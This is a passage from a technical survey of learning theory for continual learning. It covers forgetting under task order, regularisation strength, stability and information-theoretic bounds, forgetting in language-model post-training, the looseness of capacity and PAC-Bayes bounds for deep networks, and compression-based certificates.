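The final risk is the same. Alternation reduces forgetting only because the model learns each task less well to begin with, so it has less to forget. This also explains why forgetting can fall when two early tasks become less similar, a result that Lin and colleagues call surprising. The later of the two tasks has a higher risk when the model first learns it.

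A small convolutional network trained on handwritten digits showed the same patterns, with the least forgetting under an alternating order. But *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026), which studies online learning, reports that forgetting increased as two similar tasks moved further apart in a sequence with four dissimilar ones, whereas Lin and colleagues' formula predicts a decrease. An engineer would need to check either result on the model in question before using it to choose a task order.

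The formula has been more useful for judging which old tasks help a new one. An old task's influence shrinks by a factor of $r$ with each later task, so Lin and colleagues modified an existing transfer method to favour recent tasks. Average accuracy on CIFAR-100, an image collection split into tasks, rose from 74.5% to 75.3%.

### Choosing how much to change

Exact formulas can also help set training parameters. *Optimal L2 Regularization in High-dimensional Continual Linear Regression* (Karpel, Moroshko and colleagues, 2026) derives the expected risk when the learner uses an L2 penalty that treats all weights alike. The best fixed penalty strength grows with the number of tasks $T$ as $T/\ln T$, so going from 52 tasks to 520 raises it about 6.3 times. *Optimal Explicit and Implicit Regularization Strengths in High-Dimensional Continual Linear Regression* (Karpel and Soudry, 2026) does the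 same for a fixed number of gradient steps per task. With well-chosen step sizes, stopping early has asymptotically the same risk as using the best penalty.

An engineer might instead freeze most weights after the first task. He, Bai and Yang (2026), in *Exploring the Impact of Parameter Update Magnitude on Forgetting and Generalization*, conclude that this works better than training all the weights when the tasks are close together. By their formulas, this also requires that the frozen weights not matter much. Take two identical, noise-free tasks with 200 examples each, and a model with 1,000 weights whose true values form a vector of length 1. During the second task, 600 of the weights stay frozen. If the frozen weights account for 90% of the vector's squared length, freezing raises the risk on the first task by 0.68, while training all the weights lowers it by 0.16. If they account for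 only 10%, freezing lowers the risk by 0.28. The first task leaves errors in the frozen weights that the remaining weights have to compensate for.

### The oracle bound on the same kind of problem

Friedman and Meir's oracle bound on cumulative loss uses the risk of the best model for all earlier tasks on each new task. In Lin and colleagues' model with two perpendicular categories, that best model is the average of the earlier tasks' true weights. In a long alternating sequence, that average lies midway between the two categories, and its risk on the next task is 0.5. If the sequence instead switches once, halfway through, the risk is zero before the switch, jumps to 2 and then falls to 0.5 as tasks of the second kind accumulate. The average risk over the whole sequence is again 0.5, so the basic bound does not distinguish the two orders. The version that may use the best model for just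 the previous task drops to nearly zero for the single switch.

In their linear-regression test, Friedman and Meir approximated the Gibbs posterior with noisy gradient descent. Cumulative loss was much lower when the tasks switched once than when they alternated, as the second version predicts and in line with the 0.52 and 0.64 in the table. Once the model had enough weights to fit both tasks, task order hardly mattered and the bound was almost exact.

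This match is good evidence that the theorem captures how capacity and order interact for Gibbs posteriors. But the bound requires the minimisers of the true risks, which the experimenters knew only because they had created the tasks. Friedman and Meir found the bound several orders of magnitude tighter than bounds for very wide networks, but the comparison favours it because it uses this knowledge.

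### From wide networks to algorithmic stability

The formulas for linear regression capture effects of task similarity, task order and step size that a bound based on the size of the hypothesis class cannot. But the formulas hold only for linear models, and often only for Gaussian inputs. Bounds for a particular training algorithm are meant to keep some of this detail while covering a broader range of models.

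The earliest of these results concern very wide networks. As the width goes to infinity, each weight moves so little during training that the output is nearly a linear function of the weights. This is the neural tangent kernel regime. In 2020, Bennani and colleagues used it to bound the risk of orthogonal gradient descent. Their bound replaces class size with Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random labels. In 2021, Doan and colleagues described task similarity in this regime with a matrix of overlaps between tasks and concluded that similar tasks risk more forgetting. Evron and colleagues trace this conclusion to a loose upper bound, since the exact forgetting is zero when two tasks are fully aligned.

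Algorithmic stability doesn't require a wide network. It replaces class size with the most that the loss on any example can change when someone replaces one training example. Zheng and colleagues use it to bound the two gaps between risk and empirical risk in their three-part split of forgetting. For convex losses the argument is short. Suppose two training runs differ in one of a task's $n$ examples. A step picks that example with probability $1/n$, and then moves the runs apart by at most $2L\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $L$ limits how fast the loss changes with the weights. If the steps are not too large, those on shared examples never widen the distance. Each gap is therefore at most

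$$\frac{2L^2}{n}\sum\eta,$$

where the sum runs over that task's steps. Later tasks have the same data in both runs, so the limit still holds after them.

With $L=1$, 10,000 photographs and 10,000 steps a week, a constant learning rate of 0.1 gives a limit of 0.2. If the rate decays as 0.1 divided by the step number and restarts every week, the limit is 0.0002. If the decay continues across weeks, the limit is at most 0.000014 from week 2 on. However, the sum of learning rates behind these limits also bounds how far the weights can move. The guarantee is so strong under continuous decay because the learner has almost stopped learning, with its weights moving by at most 0.07 in week 2 and 0.002 in week 52.

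The other part of forgetting is the rise in training loss on old tasks. Zheng and colleagues bound it by a curvature term minus a sum of inner products between the old and new tasks' gradients. When these gradients point the same way, training on the marsh also reduces the forest loss. For the first of 52 weeks and a smoothness constant of 1, the curvature term is 2,550 with the constant rate and 0.51 with weekly restarts. The engineer needs the old photographs to calculate how much the gradients offset this term.

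Neural networks have non-convex losses, so later steps can amplify a small difference between two runs. With weekly restarts and the values above, the bound on the gap for a task more than ten weeks old is 1, which is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Zheng and colleagues also examined the theory's practical implications in experiments on two split image collections.

### Information bounds for replay

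Wen, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds of Replay-based Continual Learning*, replace class size with mutual information, a measure of how much the trained weights reveal about the training data. It is zero if the learner ignores the data and at most $\ln M$ if it chooses among $M$ classifiers. Their learner trains on $n$ current examples and a random buffer of $b$ old ones. For losses between 0 and 1, the expected gap between risk and training loss is at most

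$$\sqrt{\frac{I}{2(b+n)}},$$

where $I$ is the mutual information. The theorem needs no smoothness or convexity. With a million classifiers, 10,000 current photographs and 25,500 stored ones, the limit is 0.014.

Wen and colleagues apply this to the average risk over all tasks and treat the training loss as an unbiased estimate of that risk, but the estimate is biased when the buffer is small. Suppose a fixed classifier is always right in the marsh and wrong half the time in the forest, and the training set holds 10,000 marsh photographs and one from the forest. Because the classifier is fixed, the mutual information is zero. The expected training loss is 0.005%, but the average risk over the two sites is 25%. The theorem does hold for a risk that weights each task by its share of the training examples.

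This weakens one of their conclusions. They prove that the bound is tightest when the buffer holds a single example, and argue from this for storing few examples. But with one stored example, the old tasks have almost no weight in the risk that the theorem bounds. The result is therefore no reason to doubt the uniform-convergence theorem for replay, which gives a better guarantee for each old task when the buffer holds more examples.

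Wen and colleagues also derive versions of the bounds that use how much information the trained model gives about which of two candidate examples was in the training set. This information never exceeds $\ln2$ per example, and some versions need only the model's losses. In tests with deep networks on real datasets, the bounds closely followed the actual generalisation gap.

*Drift and Dependence* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives every task equal weight and splits the gap into a drift term and a dependence term at any chosen layer of a network. The drift term measures how far the features of training examples from an old task differ from those of the task as a whole. They differ because training has adapted the features to the stored examples. The dependence term measures how much the later layers encode about the reused examples. The paper assumes that the tasks' samples are independent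 and that the buffer is a uniform random selection. It claims a more detailed bound, but not a tighter one. Its experiments confirmed the predicted effect of buffer size and a link between gradient alignment and forgetting.

### Post-training of language models

After training a language model on a large body of text, developers usually post-train it on selected answers or with reinforcement learning. In *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) simplify this stage by assuming that the model shows old behaviour with probability $\beta$ and new behaviour otherwise. Ideally, $\beta$ would equal a target share $\alpha$. They calculate which $\beta$ a training objective favours with unlimited data, so their results contain no sample size.

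Supervised fine-tuning on new answers minimises the KL divergence from the data to the model. If the two behaviours do not overlap and the model already reproduces both perfectly, this divergence is $\ln\frac{1}{1-\beta}$. Its minimum is at $\beta=0$, so the old behaviour disappears although the model had learned it perfectly. They represent reinforcement learning by the reverse divergence, from the model to a target that contains the share $\alpha$ of old behaviour:

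$$\beta\ln\frac\beta\alpha+(1-\beta)\ln\frac{1-\beta}{1-\alpha}.$$

This is smallest at $\beta=\alpha$, so the model keeps the right share.

In this simple case, the difference comes from the target, not the direction of the divergence. Reinforcement learning protects old behaviour here because its target includes that behaviour. By the same formulas, the forward divergence from the mixed target is also smallest at $\alpha$, while the reverse divergence to a target without old behaviour is infinite unless $\beta=0$.

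Replay can add old answers to the fine-tuning data. If they make up 5% of the training answers, the optimal model gives old answers 5% of the time. In reinforcement learning, replay leaves the optimum unchanged but ensures that every batch contains at least one old answer. Without replay, if the model gives old answers 1% of the time, about 53% of batches of 64 answers would contain none.

Training can also distort the old behaviour without removing it. For two Gaussian groups of answers, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that training with the reverse divergence disturbs a correct old group only through its overlap with the new one. Their overlap measure is $e^{-\delta^2/8}$ for groups $\delta$ standard deviations apart, which is 0.14 at $\delta = 4$ and 0.0003 at $\delta = 8$. They also analyse three recent methods that train on data close to the model's own output. SDFT retains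 old behaviour if the demonstrator it learns from is strong enough, and TTT-Discover does if a strong enough penalty keeps it near a reference model. OAPL can retain only what its frozen reference model already does.

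## Why capacity bounds are loose for deep networks

For deep networks, the VC dimension or covering number in a uniform-convergence bound is usually so large that the bound exceeds 100%. Better constants would not solve this, and several theorems rule out more ambitious fixes. Most of these theorems concern a single task, but much of the reasoning extends to sequences.

### How much a network can memorise

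In *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) prove that the largest possible VC dimension of a ReLU network with $W$ weights and $L$ layers lies between $c\,WL\ln(W/L)$ and $C\,WL\ln W$, for some constants $c$ and $C$. A ReLU is a unit that outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

Bartlett and colleagues prove their lower bound with an explicit network design, so the bound can be calculated for a network of a given size. With eight layers and a million weights, the design has a VC dimension of at least 10.9 million. The VC dimension can exceed the number of weights because about 906,000 of the weights each store 12 labels as the binary digits of a single number, and the rest of the network reads out the digit that the input selects. For a ten-layer network with a million weights divided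 evenly among the layers, their upper bound is roughly 130 million.

Suppose such a network trains on 60,000 images. The VC proof adds 60,000 imaginary ones, and a class with VC dimension 10.9 million may be able to label all 120,000 in every possible way. Baxter's version of the bound then limits the gap only to 6.7, or 670 percentage points. That limit barely changes until there are more than 5.4 million training images, and lowering it to 0.1 would take about 430 billion.

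Loose constants account for most of the 430 billion, but they don't explain why the bound fails at 60,000. If the images were drawn uniformly from a set of 10.9 million that the network shatters, with arbitrary labels, no learner could do much better than guessing on images it had not seen. A theorem that covers every distribution has to allow for this one, so a useful bound needs some information about the task or about what training does.

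Real training can also reach these memorising solutions, as Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained standard networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and then trained them again after replacing every label with a random one. Without explicit regularisation, the results were:

| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
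|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1.65 million | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1.39 million | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1.74 million | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |

Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on the true labels. One network reached 95.2% training accuracy on about a million ImageNet images with random labels from 1,000 categories.

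For the Inception network, the gap between training and test accuracy is 14 points with true labels and 90 points with random ones. The hypothesis class, images and training method are the same in both cases, so a valid bound that depends only on these must be at least 90 points in both. This rules out useful bounds from the VC dimension or Rademacher complexity of the whole class. It also rules out uniform stability for networks trained this long, because uniform stability must hold whatever the labels are. Zheng and colleagues' bound on forgetting relies on uniform stability.

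The experiment does not rule out bounds that depend on the labels or on the trained weights. For instance, a PAC-Bayes bound could be small for true labels and large for random ones if memorising moves the weights further from the prior. The experiment also does not rule out uniform convergence over a smaller class of only the networks that training finds on real tasks. Much later work tried to describe such a class by limiting the size of the weights.

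### Bounds that grow with the data

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) tested several of these newer bounds in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*. They trained five-layer networks with 1,024 units per layer on handwritten digits, one example at a time, until the networks classified 99% of the training examples correctly by a fixed margin. As the number of training examples $m$ increased, the test error fell roughly as $m^{-0.43}$, but the bounds grew at least as fast as $m^{0.68}$. At these rates, using 16 times as many examples would cut the error to about a third and increase the bounds at least 6.6-fold.

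The bounds have $\sqrt m$ in the denominator, but the numerator, which depends on the norms of the trained weights, grew faster. The distance between the initial and final weights alone grew at least as $m^{0.4}$. At that rate, the divergence in a PAC-Bayes bound with Gaussians of fixed width around these two points would grow as $m^{0.8}$. The bound on the gap would then shrink only as $m^{-0.1}$, so sixteen times as many examples would reduce it by about a quarter. A better centre for the prior might not help much, because networks trained from the same initial weights on two independent samples also ended up further apart as the samples grew.

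These growth rates depend on the training settings, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a linear example in which they could calculate everything, to find out whether a better choice of hypothesis class could always fix the problem.

Each input has a signal part and a noise part. The signal is $x_1=2yu$, where the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt m$. The noise $x_2$ consists of $D$ independent Gaussian numbers with variance $32/D$ and has nothing to do with the label. The classifier outputs the sign of $w_1\cdot x_1+w_2\cdot x_2$. It starts with zero weights and takes one gradient step for each example to increase the output in the direction of the correct label. After training,

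$$w_1=2mu,\qquad w_2=\sum_{i=1}^m y_i\,x_{2,i}.$$

So $w_1$ points in exactly the right direction, while $w_2$ is a sum of the noise in the training examples. With $m=1{,}000$ and $D=1{,}000{,}000$, the output multiplied by the correct label, which is positive when the classifier is right, is roughly:

| Example | From the signal | From the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | $0\pm1$ | $4\pm1$ |
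| Training example | 4 | $32\pm1$ | $36\pm1$ |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | $-32\pm1$ | $-28\pm1$ |

The $\pm1$ is one standard deviation. A new example's noise is almost perpendicular to $w_2$, so the classifier misclassifies only about 0.004% of new examples. A training example's noise is one of the terms in $w_2$, and its squared length is about 32. Reversing the sign of that noise therefore causes the classifier to misclassify every training example.

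The reversed sample is as likely as the original because Gaussian noise is symmetric. Uniform convergence with 75% confidence can exclude a set of samples with a total probability of one quarter, but it must then bound the gap between risk and sample error for every classifier trained on a remaining sample, evaluated on every remaining sample. At least half the time, a random sample and its reversed version both remain. Nearly all the classifiers trained on those samples have a risk close to zero but misclassify every point in the reversed sample, so any uniform-convergence bound must be at least close to 1.

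Capacity bounds can remain loose even when the class contains only the classifiers that gradient descent produces. These all have a tiny risk, so there are no high-risk classifiers left to remove. A uniform bound may exclude one small-probability set of samples, and must then hold for every classifier on all the rest. But each classifier has a different sample on which its error is far from its risk, and together these samples are too many to exclude.

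Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a network with one hidden layer of 100,000 ReLUs. The network learned to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. Its test error fell as $m^{-0.5}$, where $m$ is the number of training points. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all of them, even with about 60,000 points. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple overall, with small irregularities around the training data, but this has not been established for ordinary image tasks.

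### One-sided bounds and surrogate classifiers

On the reversed sample the empirical error is far above the risk, whereas an engineer worries about a risk far above the empirical error. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their argument would not apply to a bound on only this harmful direction. They reply that existing proof techniques bound both directions, and that even PAC-Bayes bounds, which usually look one-sided, are nearly vacuous in their examples. In the linear example, a one-sided bound over the pruned class is certainly small because every classifier in that class has a tiny risk, but proving this requires knowing those risks, which the bound was supposed to provide. Nagarajan and Kolter also leave open whether uniform convergence works when training includes explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights.

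Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, apply uniform convergence to a substitute for the trained classifier. For any substitute $g$, the gap for the trained classifier $h$ is

$$R(h)-\hat R(h)=[R(h)-R(g)]+[R(g)-\hat R(g)]+[\hat R(g)-\hat R(h)].$$

In the linear example, $g$ could be the trained classifier with $w_2$ set to zero. Since $g$ has only a few weights, uniform convergence gives a good bound on the middle bracket. The last bracket is zero because both classifiers fit the training sample. The first bracket is the 0.004% that the noise adds to the risk. Uniform convergence explains why $g$ generalises, but showing that the trained classifier does too requires a separate argument about how the noise behaves on new examples.

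Negrea and colleagues make this argument for linear regression with more weights than examples, where the learner fits noisy labels exactly. They prove that uniform convergence fails here too: over any class that contains the trained model more than two thirds of the time, the expected largest gap does not settle at or below 1.5 times the noise level, although the actual risk can approach the noise level. They substitute the model that the same procedure would produce from noiseless labels. This model does satisfy uniform convergence, under conditions on the inputs that they strengthened after Alexander Tsigler pointed out an error. An engineer could not compute it, because the noiseless labels are unknown, so the method is better at explaining good performance in a known model than at certifying a particular network.

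Uniform convergence can still be useful for a small final step. Suppose the engineer has trained a network to score photographs and wants to choose the score above which one counts as "animal". *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (2026) proves that with $n$ validation examples that played no part in producing the score, the gap is at most $7\sqrt{\ln(e/\delta)/n}$ for all cut-offs at once. For 10,000 photographs and 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), this is 0.14, however many weights the network has.

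In *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan (2021) moves further from capacity bounds by estimating test performance from unlabelled data. The estimates are very precise, and he suggests that future bounds use more information about the data distribution, possibly from unlabelled examples.

### When the sample cannot reveal the risk

The linear example shows that one proof technique fails. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) ask in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* whether any formula at all could work if it used only the training sample, the trained classifier and the class it came from. Such a formula could involve margins, weight norms or the flatness of the loss.

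Alice and Bob each choose a classifier from a class that can label a collection of 20,000 photographs in every possible way. The training sample is 10,000 random draws from the collection, with replacement. Alice always outputs the same classifier, which happens to be the true labelling, while Bob picks at random among all classifiers that fit the sample. Both have zero training error, but Alice's risk is zero and Bob's is about 30%, because the sample misses about 61% of the collection and he gets half of those photographs wrong. If the true labelling is random, Alice's classifier and sample cannot be statistically distinguished from Bob's, so a formula that uses only the classifier and sample cannot give the correct risk for both.

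For a class of large VC dimension $d$ and $n\le d/2$ examples, Gastpar and colleagues prove that every such formula misestimates the risk by about $(d-n)/4d$ or more in roughly half of all cases, for at least one of these two kinds of learner. A valid upper bound has to hold for Bob, so it must be loose for Alice. This minimum error is 12.5 percentage points when $n=d/2$, and almost 25 points with 60,000 examples and a VC dimension of 10.9 million. On a two-label task where the risk is either 0 or 50%, estimating 25% for every classifier would do as well as a formula with that 25-point error.

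The theorem doesn't show that a particular bound is loose for a particular network. A bound may be tight on the tasks people care about, and engineers can check by computing it, as they have for some trained networks. Gastpar and colleagues accept that researchers can reasonably disagree about which published bounds the theorem covers and whether a bound needs to be tight everywhere.

Knowing the algorithm helps. For example, if we know that an algorithm ignores the data, we can use its training error as an estimate of its risk. But Gastpar and colleagues also prove that, in sufficiently rich classes, even a bound that uses the algorithm cannot be tight for all tasks if the algorithm learns some tasks well from few examples.

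The main example uses parity rules. An input is a row of switches, and the label depends on whether the number of "on" switches in some unknown subset is odd or even. Suppose there are 100 switches and 60 examples, and the learner prefers rules that involve only the first 60 switches. Often exactly one such rule fits the sample, even if the true rule involves a later switch. The learner picks that rule and has zero training error. On new inputs, it makes no errors if the true rule involves only the first 60 switches, but it is wrong half the time if the true rule involves a later one.

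For parity rules and deterministic learners with this kind of preference, any estimate of the risk from six or more examples is off by at least 25 percentage points with probability at least 0.32. For a version with 11 labels, it is off by at least 45 percentage points with probability at least 0.4. Holding out ten of the 60 examples would almost certainly reveal whether the learner had found the true rule. But the remaining 50 can determine a rule on at most 50 switches, so the learner could learn fewer tasks.

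*Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) identifies more precisely which preferences prevent tight bounds. For any class of large VC dimension $d$ and at most $\sqrt d/10$ examples, there is a set of rules such that, if a learner always picks a rule from the set when one fits the sample, every estimate of its risk is off by at least 25 percentage points with probability at least 1/6. For $d=10.9$ million, this result covers only samples of up to about 330 examples. To cover 60,000 examples, the VC dimension would have to be at least 360 billion. The question remains open for sample sizes between $\sqrt d$ and $d$.

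In the 2025 paper, Gastpar and colleagues also prove that a tight bound exists for any algorithm whose loss is stable enough when several training examples are removed. If training on 9,000 photographs gives nearly the same risk as training on 10,000, the other 1,000 can be held out as a test set. This stability depends on the tasks, so the random-label experiment does not rule it out.

### Thresholds and PAC-Bayes

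PAC-Bayes bounds can avoid counting weights, but Livni and Moran (2020) prove in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* that these bounds have a limit of their own. Suppose a heat sensor gives a whole number between 1 and $n$, and readings above some threshold mean "animal". For every $n$, any learner that picks a threshold consistent with the sample needs fewer than 50 examples to reach at most 25% error with 99% confidence.

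PAC-Bayes cannot show that thresholds are learnable when the number $n$ of possible inputs is unlimited. Livni and Moran prove that for every learner, sample size and number $N$, there is a task that some threshold classifies perfectly but on which the learner or the bound does badly. With probability at least 1/16, either the learner's risk is above 25% or the divergence from the prior is above $N$, and a large divergence makes the bound loose. This holds for any prior that does not depend on the sample, even one chosen by someone who knows the task exactly.

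Suppose that 49 of 50 readings stay fixed and the remaining one, just below the learner's threshold, can take any of a billion values. The learner's posterior changes from "no animal" to "animal" near that reading, so a few classifiers drawn from the posterior show roughly where it is. A single prior can't give substantial probability to a billion such posteriors, so for most positions the divergence between posterior and prior grows almost in proportion to the logarithm of the number of positions. For learners that might behave irregularly, for example by treating odd and even readings differently, Livni and Moran use Ramsey theory, which guarantees regular patterns in any sufficiently large structure, to pick out readings on which the learner's behaviour depends almost entirely on their order.

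That last step requires an enormous range of readings. The theorem implies only that the sample size needed for a useful PAC-Bayes bound grows at least as $\log^* n$, the number of times one must take the logarithm, starting from $n$, to reach 1 or less. For a sensor with $2^{64}$ possible readings, $\log^* n$ is 5. Livni and Moran call this mild dependence perhaps the biggest caveat of their result.

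PAC-Bayes works well for any real sensor. A uniform prior over $2^{64}$ thresholds gives a divergence of 44.4, so with 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, McAllester's bound on the gap is 0.054. The uniform-convergence bound for thresholds was 0.14. With this prior, the PAC-Bayes bound would be the looser of the two only if each reading were longer than about 540 bits.

Livni and Moran point out that if the learner knows how the readings are distributed, it can restrict itself to a few well-spaced thresholds and use a uniform prior over them. A prior that depends on part of the sample gives a similar result. The engineer can use 5,000 of the 10,000 readings as candidate thresholds and compute the bound on the other 5,000. The divergence is then at most 8.5 and the gap 0.047, whatever the range of the readings. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only priors that are independent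 of the whole sample.

Reviewers of *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* objected that it used a relatively loose PAC-Bayes bound and a very simple task. According to NeurIPS's 2020 meta-review, Livni and Moran replied that a tighter bound can fail too, and that the result applies to any class that contains one-dimensional thresholds. *The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (2023) extends the limitation to all classes with infinite Littlestone dimension, where an adversary can force any number of mistakes on a learner that must predict each label before seeing it. These classes include linear classifiers with real-valued inputs and, assuming unlimited precision, most neural networks.

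*Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* (2022) gives a different example, in which the task is to minimise the expected value of a convex loss. Researchers often apply PAC-Bayes to gradient descent by adding Gaussian noise to the final weights, which has given useful bounds for some deep networks. The paper constructs a problem on which this method fails, even though the prior is the average of the posteriors over all possible samples, which gives the lowest expected divergence.

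Another weakness of PAC-Bayes bounds is that they apply to a randomised predictor, and researchers have made more progress on this. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) converts these bounds into bounds for the single predictor at the posterior's centre. The conversion starts from an ordinary PAC-Bayes bound, so a large divergence between posterior and prior still makes the result loose.

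### From one task to a sequence

A theorem that covers every sequence of tasks must also cover a sequence of one task, so these limits apply to fully general continual-learning bounds. Additional tasks provide more data, but it accumulates slowly. With a VC dimension of 10.9 million and 10,000 photographs a week, the VC bound for the pooled sample would stay at 6.7 for over ten years. Even with a separate final layer for each site, the dimension that governs Baxter's requirement per site is at least 209,000 after 52 sites.

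Nagarajan and Kolter analyse only one task, but the same arithmetic extends their linear example to a sequence. Suppose each site has its own signal coordinates, which are zero at all other sites, and all sites share the million noise coordinates. Training on each new site adds that site's noise to $w_2$. After 12 sites, the total for a new forest example is $4\pm3.5$ instead of $4\pm1$, and the forest error rises from 0.004% to about 13%. The total for the original forest training examples is $36\pm3.5$, so the classifier still gets all of them right, and it still gets all of them wrong when their noise is reversed. Uniform convergence therefore fails for the old task, as it did in week 1.

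In Zheng and colleagues' three-part split of forgetting, the part that the engineer can measure on the old training photographs is therefore zero. All 13 points lie in the gap between risk and empirical risk. Testing the classifier on a few hundred labelled forest photographs that the group had never used for training would reveal the forgetting.

The results of Gastpar and colleagues apply in full when tasks are unrelated, because the labels at one site then give no information about the next. Related tasks can make these limits avoidable. Gastpar and colleagues recommend specifying, for any new bound, either which distributions it is meant for or what it assumes about the algorithm, and assuming a task environment specifies the distributions. If the parity learner has passed held-out tests at 150 sites drawn independently from one environment, its average risk at the next site is at most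 10%, with 95% confidence. The sample from the new site could not have justified this bound on its own.

Bounds for old tasks whose data are gone can use even less information than the single-task theorem allows. Reversing every forest label would change the classifier's forest risk from 4% to 96% without changing the classifier or the marsh photographs, so a bound computed only from those two would be the same in both cases.

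The threshold result also applies to a chain of posteriors, since last week's posterior is one of the priors that Livni and Moran allow. If an adversary can choose each site after seeing how the learner works, and readings have unlimited range, the bound can fail every week. The problem is much easier when sites have similar readings. Five thousand readings from earlier sites can then serve as the candidate thresholds for a new one, which leaves all 10,000 new photographs for the bound and reduces the gap from 0.047 to 0.034. If the new sensor is calibrated differently and all its readings fall between two of the old candidates, the bound still holds, but no candidate separates animals from empty scenes and the training error will be high.

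## Bounds computed for single training runs and for fine-tuning

The impossibility results do not determine whether a bound is tight for a particular network, but an engineer can find out by computing it. The computed bound is a *certificate* for one trained model, such as "error at most 17%, with 95% confidence". Most certificates for deep networks were vacuous until researchers developed two methods. One trains the network to minimise the bound, and the other compresses the network so that the bound's penalty for complexity depends only on the size of the compressed file.

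### Training on the bound

McAllester's bound holds for every posterior at once, so the engineer is free to search for the posterior with the lowest bound. With Gaussian posteriors, the search adjusts a centre and a width for each weight. If the prior has width 1, a posterior of width $\sigma$ costs

$$\tfrac12\big(\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2\big)$$

per weight, plus half the squared distance that the centre has moved. A width of 1 costs nothing, but the network must then work despite a lot of noise in that weight. A width of 0.1 costs 1.8.

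Suppose a network has a million weights and trains on 60,000 images. If every weight needs a width of 0.1, the widths alone contribute 1.8 million to the KL divergence, and the bound on the gap is 3.9. If only 1,000 weights need that precision and the rest keep the prior's width, the contribution is about 1,800 and the bound is 0.12. Gradient descent on the bound favours solutions of the second kind, whereas ordinary training does not specifically favour them.

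In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used this approach to compute non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more weights than training examples.

### Paying for a description

The other method stores the trained model in a file and uses a prior that favours short files. Suppose the engineer fixes a code in advance, in which every possible model $h$ has its own string of $\ell(h)$ bits and no string is the beginning of another. The prior is

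$$P(h)=2^{-\ell(h)}.$$

An endless sequence of fair coin tosses, written as bits, begins with the string for $h$ with probability $2^{-\ell(h)}$. These probabilities add up to at most one because the sequence can't begin with two different strings from the code.

If the posterior puts all its weight on the trained model, its divergence from this prior is $\ln(1/P(h))$, or $\ell(h)\ln2$. McAllester's bound then applies directly. For a single model, the union bound with unequal shares of $\delta$ gives the same result without the small extra terms:

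$$R(h)\le\hat R(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ell(h)\ln2+\ln\frac1\delta}{2m}}.$$

For a file of 1,000 bits, 10,000 photographs and $\delta=0.05$, the gap is $\sqrt{(693.1+3.0)/20{,}000}=0.187$. With ten times as many photographs, it is 0.059. A gap of 0.1 requires about 35 examples per bit, so a million weights stored at 4 bits each would need about 140 million examples.

The bound doesn't depend on how the engineer found the model or which loss the training minimised. The program that decodes the file can be any size, provided it was fixed before anyone saw the sample. It can contain the network's architecture, its random starting weights or, as in fine-tuning, an entire pretrained model. If the engineer tries ten file formats and keeps the best, four extra bits are enough to record the choice.

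### A shorter code for language models

Quantisation, which reduces the precision of the weights, produces a file whose size is proportional to the model's, however little the model has learned. An alternative is to encode the training data. The receiver decodes one batch at a time and repeats the training to recreate the model. But this *prequential* code has to specify the exact text, including everything that no model could predict.

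*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this code length by using two models. A teacher trains on real text. A student generates candidate batches from its own distribution, and the sender picks one so that the chosen batches follow the teacher's distribution. The student then trains on the chosen batch. Sender and receiver share a random seed, so the receiver can regenerate the same candidates and needs only the index of the chosen one. Sending that index takes roughly $\mathrm{KL}(Q_t\|P_t)$ bits at step $t$, where $Q_t$ is the teacher's distribution over batches and $P_t$ is the student's.

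Suppose the next word is either "fox" or "hare", and the teacher assigns "fox" a probability of 0.90 while the student assigns it 0.85. Sending a specific word drawn from the teacher's distribution takes an average of 0.48 bits under the student's probabilities. Sending only enough information to make the student's word follow the teacher's distribution takes about 0.016 bits. Each message also has an overhead of a few bits, which hardly matters because a message covers a batch of more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

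The simple compression bound needs independent examples and a bounded loss. Tokens in a text depend on each other, and the usual loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual token, has no upper limit. Qiu and colleagues therefore use a theorem by Finzi and colleagues from 2025. It mixes a little of the uniform distribution into the model's predictions and limits the gap to

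$$C\ln V+(\Sigma+\sqrt2)\sqrt C,\qquad C\approx\frac{\ell\ln 2}{D},$$

where $V$ is the number of possible tokens, $D$ the number of training tokens and $\Sigma$ a measure of how much the loss varies. The risk in this theorem is the expected loss on each token given the text that came before it in the training data. As with the online PAC-Bayes bound, a low value does not by itself guarantee good predictions in new documents.

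Qiu and colleagues tested transformers with 1.7 million to 247 million weights on individual characters from OpenWebText and on greyscale images, and transformers with up to a billion weights on ordinary tokens from FineWeb, a collection of web pages. With 2 billion characters of OpenWebText, the bound on the loss fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats (units of natural logarithm) as the models grew. A loss of 1.38 nats is equivalent to guessing among about four equally likely characters. Guessing uniformly among all 96 possible characters would give a loss of 4.56 nats.

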